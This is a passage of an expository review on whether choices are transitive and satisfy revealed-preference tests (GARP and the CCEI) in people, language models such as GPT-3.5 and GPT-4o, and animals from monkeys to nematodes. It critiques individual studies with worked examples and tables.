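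The researchers go too far when they conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain these cycles. Their theorem concerns a person's true choice rates and response times, which an experimenter can only estimate from a limited number of answers. For example, one person in the scanner chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, chose the $425 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60%. The response times supported all three preferences. But 60% is 12 choices out of 20, and someone indifferent between those two gambles would have about a one-in-four chance of choosing the $450 one 12 or more times.

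This cycle also runs the opposite way from Tversky's, with the better odds chosen in the small comparisons and the larger prize chosen in the big one. Ranyard and colleagues included the scanner experiment in their analysis, and every violation in their fitted models ran in Tversky's direction. The example may therefore be a fluke. However, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say their most frequent cycles involve similar chains, in which people accept a series of small trade-offs and then reverse them in a single large choice.

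### How common cycles are

Estimates of how many people have cyclic preferences range from 1 in 18 in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues to 7 in 22 in Birnbaum's. The lower figure comes from a test that can miss cycles, and the higher one counts people who had them only some of the time. These results suggest that between a tenth and a third of people have real cycles among gambles like these, and that most people's choices fit transitive preferences once we allow for errors and changes of mind.

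Cycles are more common with some options than others. The counts that Regenwetter and colleagues give for their 18 participants imply that about 11% of triples were cyclic in each cash set, but only 3% in the set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Choosing by coin flip would make 25% of triples cyclic. The raw counts include errors, so part of the gap may arise because people had stronger preferences among the goods than among sums of money a dollar or two apart, and so made fewer errors.

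The way options are presented also affects whether people's choices form cycles. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports violations of transitivity in three experiments, identified using the statistical approach of Regenwetter and colleagues. People were much more likely to satisfy transitivity when the display helped them combine each option's features into an overall impression. This fits the additive difference model, in which cycles arise because people compare options one feature at a time.

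Most of these experiments used options that were likely to produce cycles according to some theory. In some sets, each gamble was slightly riskier than the last but offered a slightly larger prize. In others, each gamble was likely to pay more than the next. Cycles are probably rarer among everyday options, which seldom follow these patterns.

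## Whether budget choices fit a utility function, in people and in language models

Outside the laboratory, people seldom choose between just two options. A shopper chooses from every combination of goods she can afford, so a single purchase shows how she ranks one bundle against many others. Economists test whether such choices are coherent by checking whether one utility function could account for all the purchases she makes at different prices.

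### Preferences revealed by spending

Suppose that on occasion $t$ the prices are $p^t$ and a shopper buys the bundle $x^t$. Both are lists with one number per good, so she spends $p^t \cdot x^t$, the sum of price times quantity. If another bundle $x^s$ would have cost no more at those prices, her purchase directly reveals that she finds $x^t$ at least as good. If $x^s$ would have cost less, her purchase reveals that she strictly prefers $x^t$.

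These comparisons can form chains. If $x^1$ is directly revealed at least as good as $x^2$, and $x^2$ as $x^3$, we write $x^1 \, R \, x^3$ even if she never had the chance to choose between $x^1$ and $x^3$. GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, forbids any chain that ends in a contradiction:

$$x^t \, R \, x^s \quad \Rightarrow \quad p^s \cdot x^t \ge p^s \cdot x^s.$$

In words, if her purchases reveal that $x^t$ is at least as good as $x^s$, then $x^t$ must have cost at least as much as $x^s$ when she bought $x^s$.

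The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is exactly what utility maximization requires. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give a modern proof. For any finite set of purchases, these statements are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- Some utility function, under which there is always a slightly better bundle nearby, ranks each purchase at least as high as everything that cost no more at the time.
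- There are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ such that $u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t \, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$ for every pair of purchases.

The number $u_t$ is the utility of purchase $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper at the time. Under the inequality, another bundle can be better than the one she bought only if it cost more, and by at most what the extra money was worth. If such numbers exist, the utility function can also be continuous, increasing and concave, meaning it has diminishing returns. Usually many functions fit the same purchases.

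### A violation and its size

A shopper faces a price of 1 for apples and 2 for pears, and buys 2 apples and 4 pears. Later apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Then

$$p^1 \cdot x^1 = 10, \quad p^1 \cdot x^2 = 8, \qquad p^2 \cdot x^2 = 10, \quad p^2 \cdot x^1 = 8.$$

Because she bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive, she spent 10 each time when the other bundle cost 8. She therefore revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other. Her choices violate GARP, so no utility function that always favours having more can explain both purchases.

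The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures the size of a violation. Economists count a purchase as revealing a preference only over bundles that cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the shopper spent, and the CCEI is the largest $e$ that leaves no contradiction. With $e = 0.9$, the limit is 9, the other bundle still costs less, and the contradiction remains. With $e = 0.8$, which is her CCEI, the limit is 8, neither bundle costs less than that, and the contradiction disappears.

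Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects to the many papers that describe such a shopper as wasting 20% of her income, because waste implies a goal she could have reached for less, and no utility function fits her purchases. Polisson and Quah interpret the index more carefully. If her CCEI is 0.9, then under some utility function she never overpaid by materially more than 10% for the utility she got, but under every well-behaved utility function she overpaid by about that much at least once. The index therefore describes her worst purchase under the most favourable utility function, so one careless purchase can determine it.

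Echenique illustrates the problem with Alice and Bob, who each spend a budget of 1 on two goods in ten periods. The prices are 1/3 and 1 in odd periods and 1/2 each in even periods. Alice spends 10% of her budget on the first good and 90% on the second, except in the last period, when she does the opposite. Bob switches every period. His preferences are much less stable than hers, but both have a CCEI of 0.8. Other indices count different things:

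| Index | What it counts | Apples and pears | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | The efficiency left after one cut to all budgets, just large enough to remove the contradictions | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Varian's index, averaged | The same, with a separate cut for each budget and the smallest average cut | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.9 |
| Houtman–Maks index | The largest share of purchases that satisfy GARP together | 1/2 | 9/10 | 5/10 |
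| Money pump index, worst cycle | What a trader could extract, as a share of spending | 20% | 30% | 30% |

The money pump index is the share of the shopper's spending that a trader could gain by exploiting her contradictory choices. If he buys each of two bundles of fruit when it costs 8 and sells it to her when she would pay 10, he gains 4 of the 20 she spends. This index and the CCEI measure how serious a contradiction is but don't distinguish Alice from Bob, at least when the money pump index uses only the worst cycle. The Houtman–Maks index does distinguish them, but it treats a purchase off by a penny the same as one off by half the budget. Echenique recommends reporting several indices together.

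### How hard the test is

A high score means little if almost anyone would get one. With the two fruit budgets above, someone who picks a random point on each budget line violates GARP only one time in nine, because both points must fall on the third of their line that she could also afford under the other budget. If she had 30 to spend the second time instead of 10, she couldn't violate GARP at all, because she couldn't have afforded any bundle that uses up the larger budget the first time.

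A test's power is its ability to catch incoherent choosers. Researchers usually measure it by simulating people who choose at random from the same budgets and counting how many violate GARP, a method Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987. The more often the budget lines cross, the more of these simulated people the test will catch. Adding rounds can lower a chooser's CCEI but never raise it, so scores from tests of different lengths are not directly comparable.

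How often random choices fail a test is an imperfect measure of what the test can detect. Echenique describes a chooser who spends 98% of her budget on the second of three goods in one round and 98% on the third good in the next. In each round, one good is on sale at 0.1 and the others cost 1. If the third good is on sale in the first round and the second good in the next, her CCEI is about 0.2. If the second round's sale is on the first good instead, she doesn't violate GARP. Yet simulated random choices are equally likely to violate GARP in both designs.

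People's scores depend heavily on the test. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed choices by 154 people who divided money among three assets in each of 50 rounds. Each asset paid out in only one of three states, and prices varied widely. Only 20 people (13%) satisfied GARP exactly. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) reports an average CCEI of 0.870 for the same people. In an easier experiment with two goods and 25 rounds, described below, people averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

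There is no natural cut-off for a good score. Hal Varian, the economist who gave GARP its name, suggested 0.95 "for sentimental reasons", because it is familiar from statistical testing. Researchers have linked higher scores to greater wealth, notably among Dutch households, though others doubt that the scores measure a lasting trait.

### The first budget tests of GPT

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was the model behind ChatGPT at the time and is now several generations old. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods whose prices varied. The task had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for the model and money for a stranger; or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times at temperature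 zero and gave the same tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample.

| Goods | People, average CCEI | GPT, average CCEI | GPT runs with no violation | GPT, prices restated | GPT, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 95 of 100 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 89 of 100 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 81 of 100 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
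| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 92 of 100 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The test had ample power by Bronars's standard, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. GPT's scores were about the same at higher temperatures and when the prompt gave the model an age, gender, education or ethnicity.

The last two columns show that the result depended on how the choices were presented. The original prompts stated prices as "1 point = X units". When the prompts used "Y points = 1 unit" instead, with the same budgets, GPT's scores fell well below people's original scores. GPT's scores also fell when it had to pick one of 11 points on the budget line. People's scores fell too, but by less.

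A model with a different stable utility function for each wording would still score close to 1 within each wording, but GPT's choices became less consistent with one another under the new wording. Arithmetic errors are one possible reason, since a model has to work out how many points will buy the bundle it prefers. A budget test can't easily distinguish a model with no settled preference from one that miscalculates.

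### Simple rules with perfect scores

A program that answered "50 points each" in every round, without reading the prices, would have a CCEI of 1, because someone with the utility function $U(x, y) = xy$ would also spend half the budget on each good. Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT bought less of a good when its relative price rose, by correlating relative quantities with relative prices. The program would pass that check too, with a correlation of −1, because 50 points buy less of a more expensive good.

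GPT-3.5 did respond to prices. But the utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to its choices suggest another simple rule. They used a standard form, which for two goods ranks bundles by

$$\alpha x^\rho + (1-\alpha) y^\rho.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on one good, and $\rho$ describes how readily the chooser substitutes one good for the other. Across the four pairs of goods, GPT's $\alpha$ ranged from 0.50 to 0.51 and its $\rho$ from 0.47 to 0.52, while people's $\alpha$ ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and their $\rho$ from 0.33 to 0.98. People put a weight of 0.74 on their own payment and 0.26 on a stranger's. GPT gave almost equal weight to the two payments, as it did to meat and tomatoes.

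If both numbers are exactly one half, the chooser maximizes $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. Say that one point buys $a$ units of the first good or $b$ units of the second, and that she spends $m_x$ points on the first and $m_y$ on the second. At the best division, the last point spent on each good adds the same utility:

$$\frac{\sqrt{a}}{2\sqrt{m_x}} = \frac{\sqrt{b}}{2\sqrt{m_y}} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \frac{m_x}{m_y} = \frac{a}{b}.$$

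She therefore divides her points in the same ratio as the two numbers in the prompt, a rule that a program could follow without knowing what the goods are. If one point buys 3 units of meat or 1 unit of tomatoes, she spends 75 points on meat and 25 on tomatoes.

We can't tell from averages whether GPT-3.5 used this rule, but it would also help explain what happened when the wording changed. In the new wording, the numbers in the prompt were prices, and a chooser who divides her points in the ratio of the prices always buys equal quantities of both goods. For risky assets, the correlation between relative quantities and prices went from −0.98 to −0.05. Equal quantities would still satisfy GARP, so GPT must also have made errors or mixed several rules. Chen and colleagues suggest that it defaulted to splitting things 50–50. That can't fully explain the results either, because a strict 50–50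 split of the points would have produced a CCEI of 1 and a correlation of −1.

Another limitation is that GARP doesn't test whether the utility function is a sensible one. Someone who always puts all her money on one asset satisfies GARP, even when another asset is just as likely to pay out and costs half as much. Dembo and colleagues therefore computed stricter versions of the CCEI for their 154 participants, who knew that one state had a probability of 1/3 but not how the remaining 2/3 was divided between the other two. The share of participants scoring above 0.9 was 68% when the utility function had to be consistent with the odds they knew, 45% when it also had to treat all three states as equally likely, and 29% when it had to be an expected utility.

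In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) knew of no budget test of expected utility on language models. Researchers have studied the models' attitudes to risk in other ways. For example, Buchanan and Foster estimated models' risk aversion from choices between investments.

### Later tests on language models

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the four tasks with newer models, again with 25 rounds and 100 runs.

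| Model | Risky assets | Self or stranger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than the people in Chen and colleagues' experiment on both tasks, while Llama scored lower than people on risky assets. The two small models, Llama and Qwen, did worse when all 25 rounds were in one prompt and when they had to pick from 21 listed options. In the main condition, each model could see its earlier answers, so some of the consistency may come from repeating the same method. Running each round in a fresh context, as Mazeika and colleagues did for their forced choices, would rule this out.

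Wang, Yao and colleagues also gave the models personas that varied in gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation. None of these had a significant effect on the CCEI. But Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports that expert personas lowered the CCEI of OpenAI's o1-mini. Its average was 0.916 with a basic prompt, 0.298 with a system prompt that made it an economist, and 0.127 with one that made it a biotechnology expert.

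Wen's figures are hard to accept. A CCEI of 0.127 requires a cycle of purchases in which every rejected bundle cost at most about an eighth of what the agent spent. An agent could produce one by spending its whole budget on the more expensive good when it costs eight times as much as the other, but so could a misread price or a scoring error. The basic agent also had 99 GARP violations, apparently in 100 runs, so the choices were inconsistent even without role prompts. The comparison figures are doubtful too. Wen reports 3 violations in 100 runs for Chen and colleagues' GPT, but an average CCEI of 0.873. The 97 runs without violations would each score 1, so the average should be at least 0.97. The roles may still have had some effect, since Wen's prompts also described each agent's decision-making style, but this study is weak evidence that they did.

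Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied a budget test to moral judgments instead of goods. The study asked 39 models five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, or to restrict people's autonomy for the good of society. Models answered on a scale from 0 to 5. In each of 161 rounds, a model had to choose one of 100 combinations of answers, all satisfying a linear constraint that worked like a budget, so agreeing more with one statement might require agreeing less with another. Because the best answer to a moral question need not be the highest number, some coefficients in the constraint were negative, so that a model could raise two answers together and overshoot the position it preferred.

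None of the models satisfied GARP exactly. This is only mild evidence that they are incoherent, because the 100 combinations were a random sample and might not include the one a coherent model would choose. Seror compared each model with simulated choosers who picked at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models were more consistent than 95% of these choosers. About two would be by chance, so there is some real structure in the models' choices, but the test couldn't distinguish most of the models from random choosers at that level.

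The seven models that passed included Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest, and a version of GPT-4. Their estimated ideal answers were all between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the midpoint of the scale. A program that always picked the combination nearest the middle would also look consistent. Seror warns that coherence here may be "surface-level mimicry of moral discourse".

### GARP as a training signal

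Andrews points out that a GARP test can evaluate a language model without correct answers or human ratings, which most evaluations need. A developer can generate budgets, ask the model to divide them, and compute $1 - \text{CCEI}$ from its answers. This number could serve as a score or as a penalty to reduce in training. The developer could also describe the same budget in several ways, so that the penalty covers contradictions between wordings.

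The CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose a shopper buys the bundle (2, 2) at prices (1, 1), though (3, 1) would also have cost 4. At prices (2, 1), she buys (3, 1) for 7, though (2, 2) would have cost only 6. These choices violate GARP, but any cut to her budgets, however small, removes the contradiction. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the prices are independent random draws from continuous distributions and the model always spends its whole budget. The money pump index doesn't have this problem, but it can jump when a choice changes slightly, which is awkward for training.

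A penalty of this kind doesn't specify which preferences the model should have. Andrews accepts this and proposes using the penalty alongside other training signals. If it were used alone, a model could avoid it by learning to spend half of every budget on each good, without learning to weigh the goods against each other.

Aguiar and Kashaev also object that the penalty might interfere with the training algorithm, that a developer has to decide how much weight to give it, and that the CCEI may be too sensitive to the design of the test to be a good target. They instead fine-tuned a model on coherent examples from 50,000 artificial consumers, each of whom made 50 choices that together satisfied GARP. The model, Chronos-2, forecasts series of numbers and is not a language model. They then had it predict the choices of the 154 people that Dembo and colleagues studied. Fine-tuning reduced the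 prediction error by 31% for the next round, and by 17–18% on average over the next 5 to 15 rounds.

This result concerns how well the model predicts people, most of whom violated GARP, not whether its own choices are coherent. It is also unclear how much the artificial consumers' coherence contributed to the improvement, because Aguiar and Kashaev compared the fine-tuned model with the original, which had no special training on budgets. Any artificial consumers who spent their whole budget, coherent or not, would have taught the model that people buy fewer units when prices rise. Fine-tuning a second model on consumers who choose at random would show how much of the improvement depends on GARP.

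## How consistency varies with human ability and across animal species

People and rats can choose consistently without checking their choices against GARP. They may do so by reasoning carefully about each trade-off, or through a much simpler process that happens not to produce contradictions. If reasoning is responsible, consistency should rise with intelligence, both among people and between species.

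### Consistency in a national sample

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, looked for such differences among 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts by clicking on a budget line. Only one account would pay out, and each had an equal chance. At the end, the computer picked a round at random, and participants received 25 euro cents for every point in that round's winning account.

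The average CCEI was 0.881. High earners scored 0.033 higher than low earners, people with more education 0.026 higher than people with less, men 0.024 higher than women, and younger people 0.051 higher than older people. These gaps are modest compared with the standard deviation between individuals, which the study's regressions imply is about 0.13, so many people with little schooling were more consistent than many graduates.

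GARP doesn't rule out betting everything on the more expensive of two equally likely payoffs, so Choi and colleagues also computed a stricter score. Because the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, a person who picks 60 points in one and 30 in the other should be willing to pick the reverse when the prices are swapped. The researchers added these mirror-image choices to each person's real ones and recalculated the CCEI. The average fell to 0.733.

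The study's best-known finding is that households had more wealth when the person who managed their finances scored higher. In the main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher went with 18% more wealth. Other versions of the analysis gave 15% to 19%. The analyses compared households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structure, and the association changed little when the researchers also accounted for attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan.

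Choi and colleagues conclude that the experiment measures an ability to make good decisions in many areas of life. The evidence is suggestive, but the estimate is imprecise. The main analysis uses the logarithm of wealth, which leaves out households in debt. When the researchers measured wealth in euros instead, the result was only marginally significant (p = 0.054). Comparing households also can't show whether consistency helps people accumulate wealth or wealth gives people more practice at dividing money between investments.

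The score correlates surprisingly weakly with reasoning ability as usually tested. Among 467 participants who also took a three-question test of the ability to resist intuitive wrong answers, the correlation between the two scores was 0.19, so each accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other.

### Cognitive skill and simple choices

In *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) found links of similar strength among 1,066 trainee truck drivers in the United States. The trainees took a non-verbal IQ test and made two sets of choices. In one, they chose between a fixed lottery, such as an even chance of $10 or $2, and a certain payment that rose from question to question. In the other, they chose between $80 later and a smaller sum sooner.

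A consistent person switches at most once in each series. Suppose a trainee takes $5 over the lottery but then takes the lottery over $6. Since she presumably prefers $6 to $5, she has a preference cycle: $6 over $5, $5 over the lottery, and the lottery over $6.

Trainees in the top quarter of IQ scores were about 25% more likely than those in the bottom quarter to be consistent about risk, and about 15% more likely to be consistent about delay. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for schooling, income, age, race and personality. Across all trainees, IQ correlated at 0.22 with consistency about risk and 0.21 with consistency about delay.

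The correlation between trainees' consistency about risk and their consistency about delay was only 0.24. If there were one general ability to choose consistently, we might expect the two to be much more closely related to each other than to IQ. The correlation somewhat understates the relationship, because each trainee was recorded only as consistent or not. For example, if 70% of people are consistent on one task and 90% on another, the correlation can't be higher than about 0.51. Even so, trainees who were consistent about risk were often inconsistent about delay.

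Burks and colleagues suggest that people perceive an option's value with some noise, and that as options get more complex, the noise grows faster for people with weaker cognitive skills. This fits the view that people have stable utilities but make errors. It would also explain why IQ mattered more for the lotteries, which are harder to evaluate than a sum of money on a known date.

### Children and economists

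Testing children is another way to vary reasoning ability. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) gave schoolchildren and economics undergraduates 11 lists of bundles, each made up of bags of crisps and boxes of fruit juice. The bundles on each list lay along a budget line, so participants didn't need arithmetic to stay within a budget. Once participants had marked their favourite bundle on every list, the researchers picked one list and gave them the bundle they had chosen from it.

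| Group | Number | Average choices that violated GARP | Average efficiency index | Share with no violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders (about 7) | 31 | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Sixth graders (about 11) | 42 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates (about 21) | 55 | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Simulated random choosers | – | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

Even the seven-year-olds were far more consistent than random choices would be. Consistency improved until about age 11 and then hardly changed, even though the undergraduates were a more select group. The undergraduates may have cared less about the snacks, and a harder test might have separated them from the sixth graders. Among the 37 sixth graders whose mathematics test scores were available, higher scores went with fewer violations, but the standard error was larger than the estimated effect, so the sample was too small to tell us much.

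Harbaugh and colleagues first tried using economics faculty and graduate students as the adult comparison. These participants knew the theory and were mainly worried about embarrassing themselves. Most picked the bundle at one end of each list, and later explained that they knew this would satisfy GARP. Because they knew how to pass the test, they scored well while ignoring their own preferences.

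### Do the scores measure a lasting trait?

All these comparisons assume that a consistency score reflects something stable about a person. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues tested this in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (2022), using eight data sets covering more than 1,600 people. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. By the convention they used, reliability below 0.5 is poor and 0.75 or above is good.

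In their own experiments, participants divided hypothetical money between themselves and their best friend using three displays: a graph, a slider and a list of bundles. In the larger experiment, with 148 people, the reliability of the CCEI was about 0.4 across displays and between 0.43 and 0.52 when people repeated the task with the same display. For 97 people who used the graph again five months later, reliability over that period was 0.51. Letting people revise some of their choices didn't improve reliability.

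Nitsch and colleagues also split the Dutch data from *Who Is (More) Rational?* in half and found a reliability of 0.50. That figure is for tests of about 12 rounds, and longer tests are usually more reliable. A standard formula for doubling a test's length gives a reliability of about $2 \times 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67$ for the full 25 rounds. This is only a rough estimate, because the formula assumes that scores are averages and the CCEI is not an average.

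The researchers think the main problem is that people differ too little, since most scores are close to 1. This would be good news for economists who want to model everyone as maximizing a utility function, but it makes individual scores hard to use. If scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and reliability $\rho$, and the average doesn't change between tests, then predicting that a person will repeat her first score gives a mean squared error of

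$$2(1-\rho)\sigma^2.$$

Predicting the group average for everyone gives an error of $\sigma^2$. At a reliability of 0.5, using each person's score as the prediction gives the same error, so the score helps only if the forecaster adjusts it towards the average.

Low reliability doesn't explain away the link with wealth, because random error in a score usually makes a real association look weaker than it is. The more serious worry is that the score may measure skill at one kind of task.

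### From the laboratory to the supermarket

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared how consistently people chose in an experiment and when shopping. Several of the researchers also worked on the first budget tests of GPT. The 2025 study used purchase records from a supermarket chain in southern China for customers who had bought both meat and vegetables every month for two years. The researchers reconstructed 24 budget choices for each customer from monthly quantities and average prices. They then invited customers to local stores, where 1,055 of them divided tokens between two risky accounts in 22 rounds.

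The average CCEI was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the correlation between the two was −0.011. Three other indices gave correlations between −0.007 and 0.050.

| Comparison | Correlations of CCEI scores |
|---|---|
| Risky accounts and supermarket | −0.01 |
| Risky accounts and sharing money (experiment) | 0.41 |
| Risky accounts and buying food (experiment) | 0.31 |
| Sharing money and buying food (experiment) | 0.25 |
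| Different pairs of food categories (supermarket) | −0.05 to 0.17 |
| Different two-year periods (supermarket) | 0.11 to 0.19 |

The three correlations within the experiment come from another 302 customers and are high enough to suggest that something carries over between tasks with a similar layout. One task was to divide a budget between ham and tomatoes, so the subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the experiment and the supermarket.

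The supermarket score is a poor measure of individuals, since even the same shopper's scores in different years are only weakly related. Unreliability multiplies a true correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$, where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. With reliabilities of 0.5 for the experiment and 0.15 for the supermarket score, this factor is about 0.27. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as 0.14, which a sample of 1,055 would almost certainly detect. A true correlation of 0.15 would appear as 0.04, which the study could easily miss. The data therefore rule out a strong general trait but not a weak one.

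Different things predicted higher scores in the two settings. Customers who shopped on ten more days a month had supermarket scores about 0.024 higher. This could reflect experience, or it could be because monthly totals are less erratic when they combine more trips. IQ had no significant relationship with the CCEI in either setting. In the experiment, though, people with higher IQs did better on a stricter measure that penalized putting more tokens in the account that gave less money per token. That mistake is a failure to understand the task, so it makes sense that intelligence would help people avoid it.

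Chen and colleagues conclude that consistency may have several dimensions, as intelligence does. If so, the Dutch finding about wealth could still be correct. Someone who chooses carefully among unfamiliar prices and payoffs on a screen may also manage a mortgage carefully, yet be no more consistent than other people when buying vegetables.

### Animals with budgets

Economists and psychologists have given animals budgets since the 1970s. In the usual design, a rat or pigeon can press levers a limited number of times a day, and each lever delivers a different food or drink. The number of presses is the animal's income, and the amount delivered per press sets the price. Each budget lasts about two weeks, until consumption settles. The experimenters then raise the price of one good and adjust the animal's income so that it can still get just what it had been consuming.

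An animal violates GARP if it responds by consuming more of the good whose price rose, because it could have had the new bundle for less at the old prices. According to Harbaugh and colleagues, 87% of rats and 81% of pigeons consumed less of the good instead. They note that this test is much weaker than the ones people take. If the old bundle lies in the middle of the new budget line, an animal that picks a random point on it will pass half the time.

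Capuchin monkeys have passed a similar test with money. In a study published in 2006, the economist Keith Chen and the psychologists Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchins to trade metal tokens for food. A monkey received 12 tokens and spent them on two foods sold by different experimenters. The researchers then halved the price of one food and reduced the number of tokens to compensate. For example, a monkey that had bought six pieces of each food would need only nine tokens to buy the same bundle. The capuchins bought more of the cheaper food, as GARP requires.

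The capuchins that passed the budget test were still sensitive to how a gamble was presented. One experimenter showed a single piece of apple and half the time added a second. Another showed two pieces and half the time took one away. Both offered the same gamble, but the monkeys traded with the first experimenter in about 70% of cases.

Alexandre Pastor-Bernier, Charles Plott and Wolfram Schultz mapped the preferences of rhesus macaques in more detail. They offered the monkeys choices between bundles of two drinks and adjusted the amounts until an animal chose each bundle equally often. They repeated this to draw indifference curves, which connect bundles that the animal values equally. In their 2017 report, the curves didn't cross, they predicted choices that the researchers hadn't used to draw them, and the monkeys' preferences were transitive. Plott had earlier proposed that people discover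 their preferences through practice, and these monkeys had practised a great deal.

The simplest animal to pass the GARP test is *C. elegans*, a nematode worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Experimenters held each worm between two streams of different bacteria and varied the density of each stream. A denser stream gives more food for the same time spent eating, so changing the densities changed how much of one food a worm had to give up to eat more of the other. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that the worms' choices satisfied GARP, as if they were maximizing utility. Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025), in *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, add that the worms behave as if the effort needed to get a food lowers its value.

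A worm that always spent half its time in each stream would have a CCEI of 1 without calculating anything, like the program that splits every budget evenly. The actual worms may do something more elaborate, but we can't tell from GARP alone how much more.

### Animals that contradict themselves

Other experiments have also found that animals make inconsistent choices, often between options that vary on two features. Thomas Waite offered gray jays raisins in a wire tube, where going further in presumably felt more dangerous. The birds could have one raisin 28 cm from the entrance, two at 42 cm or three at 56 cm. They tended to prefer one raisin to two and two to three, but not one to three. Sharoni Shafir found cycles in some honeybees' choices between artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. Both designs resemble Tversky's gambles, in that neighbouring options differ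 slightly on each feature.

A second kind of inconsistency appears when researchers add an option. A chooser with a fixed ranking who prefers A to B shouldn't switch to B just because a worse option, C, is added. Melissa Bateson, Susan Healy and Andrew Hurly found that wild rufous hummingbirds changed their preferences between two artificial flowers when a third was present. The flowers differed in the amount and sweetness of their nectar.

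Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested the preferences of a slime mould, a single-celled organism with no neurons. Slime moulds avoid light, so the researchers offered it foods that varied in quality and in how brightly they were lit. Its preferences were transitive when it chose between two options at a time, but adding a poor third option made one of the original two more attractive.

*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that *C. elegans* worms crawling towards attractive smells also violated transitivity, and that they changed their preferences when another smell was added. The study traces this to individual sensory neurons, where the response to one smell can alter the response to another. The worms that passed GARP were choosing between foods to eat, while these were following odours. The same 302 neurons can produce consistent choices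 in one task and cycles in another, so the size of the nervous system can't explain the difference.

### Hunger and other changes of state

Some apparent contradictions may be sensible responses to a change in the animal's state, such as its hunger or thirst. Suppose a rat has 12 lever presses a day to spend on food and water. On Monday, a unit of food requires 2 presses and a unit of water requires 1. The rat is hungry and takes 5 units of food and 2 of water. On Tuesday, the press requirements are reversed, and the rat is thirsty and takes 2 units of food and 5 of water. On each day, the other day's bundle would have required only 9 presses, so the choices violate GARP, with a CCEI of 0.75.

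Yet the rat may have done exactly what was best for it each day. Its choices maximize

$$U(\text{food}, \text{water}; \omega) = \omega \ln(\text{food}) + (1-\omega)\ln(\text{water}),$$

where $\omega$ is its relative need for food, 5/6 on Monday and 1/6 on Tuesday. Choi and colleagues make the general point for people: if such a hidden factor stays fixed, the choices satisfy GARP, and if it changes, they may not. The supermarket customers may be an example. Chen and colleagues found that their preferences shifted towards vegetables in spring, when most vegetables are at their freshest, and this seasonal change lowered their consistency over the year.

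An experiment can also change how hungry an animal is. A person can read about a third option, but a bird has to learn about it by trying it repeatedly. If that option is poor, the bird eats less during training and may be hungrier when it chooses. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik tested this with European starlings in 2004. Adding a poor option changed the birds' preferences between the other two when it also left them in a different energy state. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the difference in energy state.

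This result casts doubt on earlier findings in trained animals, possibly including the hummingbirds. The same explanation fits the slime mould less naturally, since it can respond to a new food without long training. The explanation also needs independent evidence each time, because assuming a hidden change of state could explain away any set of choices. The starling study is persuasive because the researchers controlled the birds' state directly. Haley and Chalasani (2024), in *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis*, argue that nematodes are well suited to this kind of work. The worms' foraging decisions also depend on internal state and past experience, and researchers can study the neurons involved one at a time.

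### What intelligence contributes

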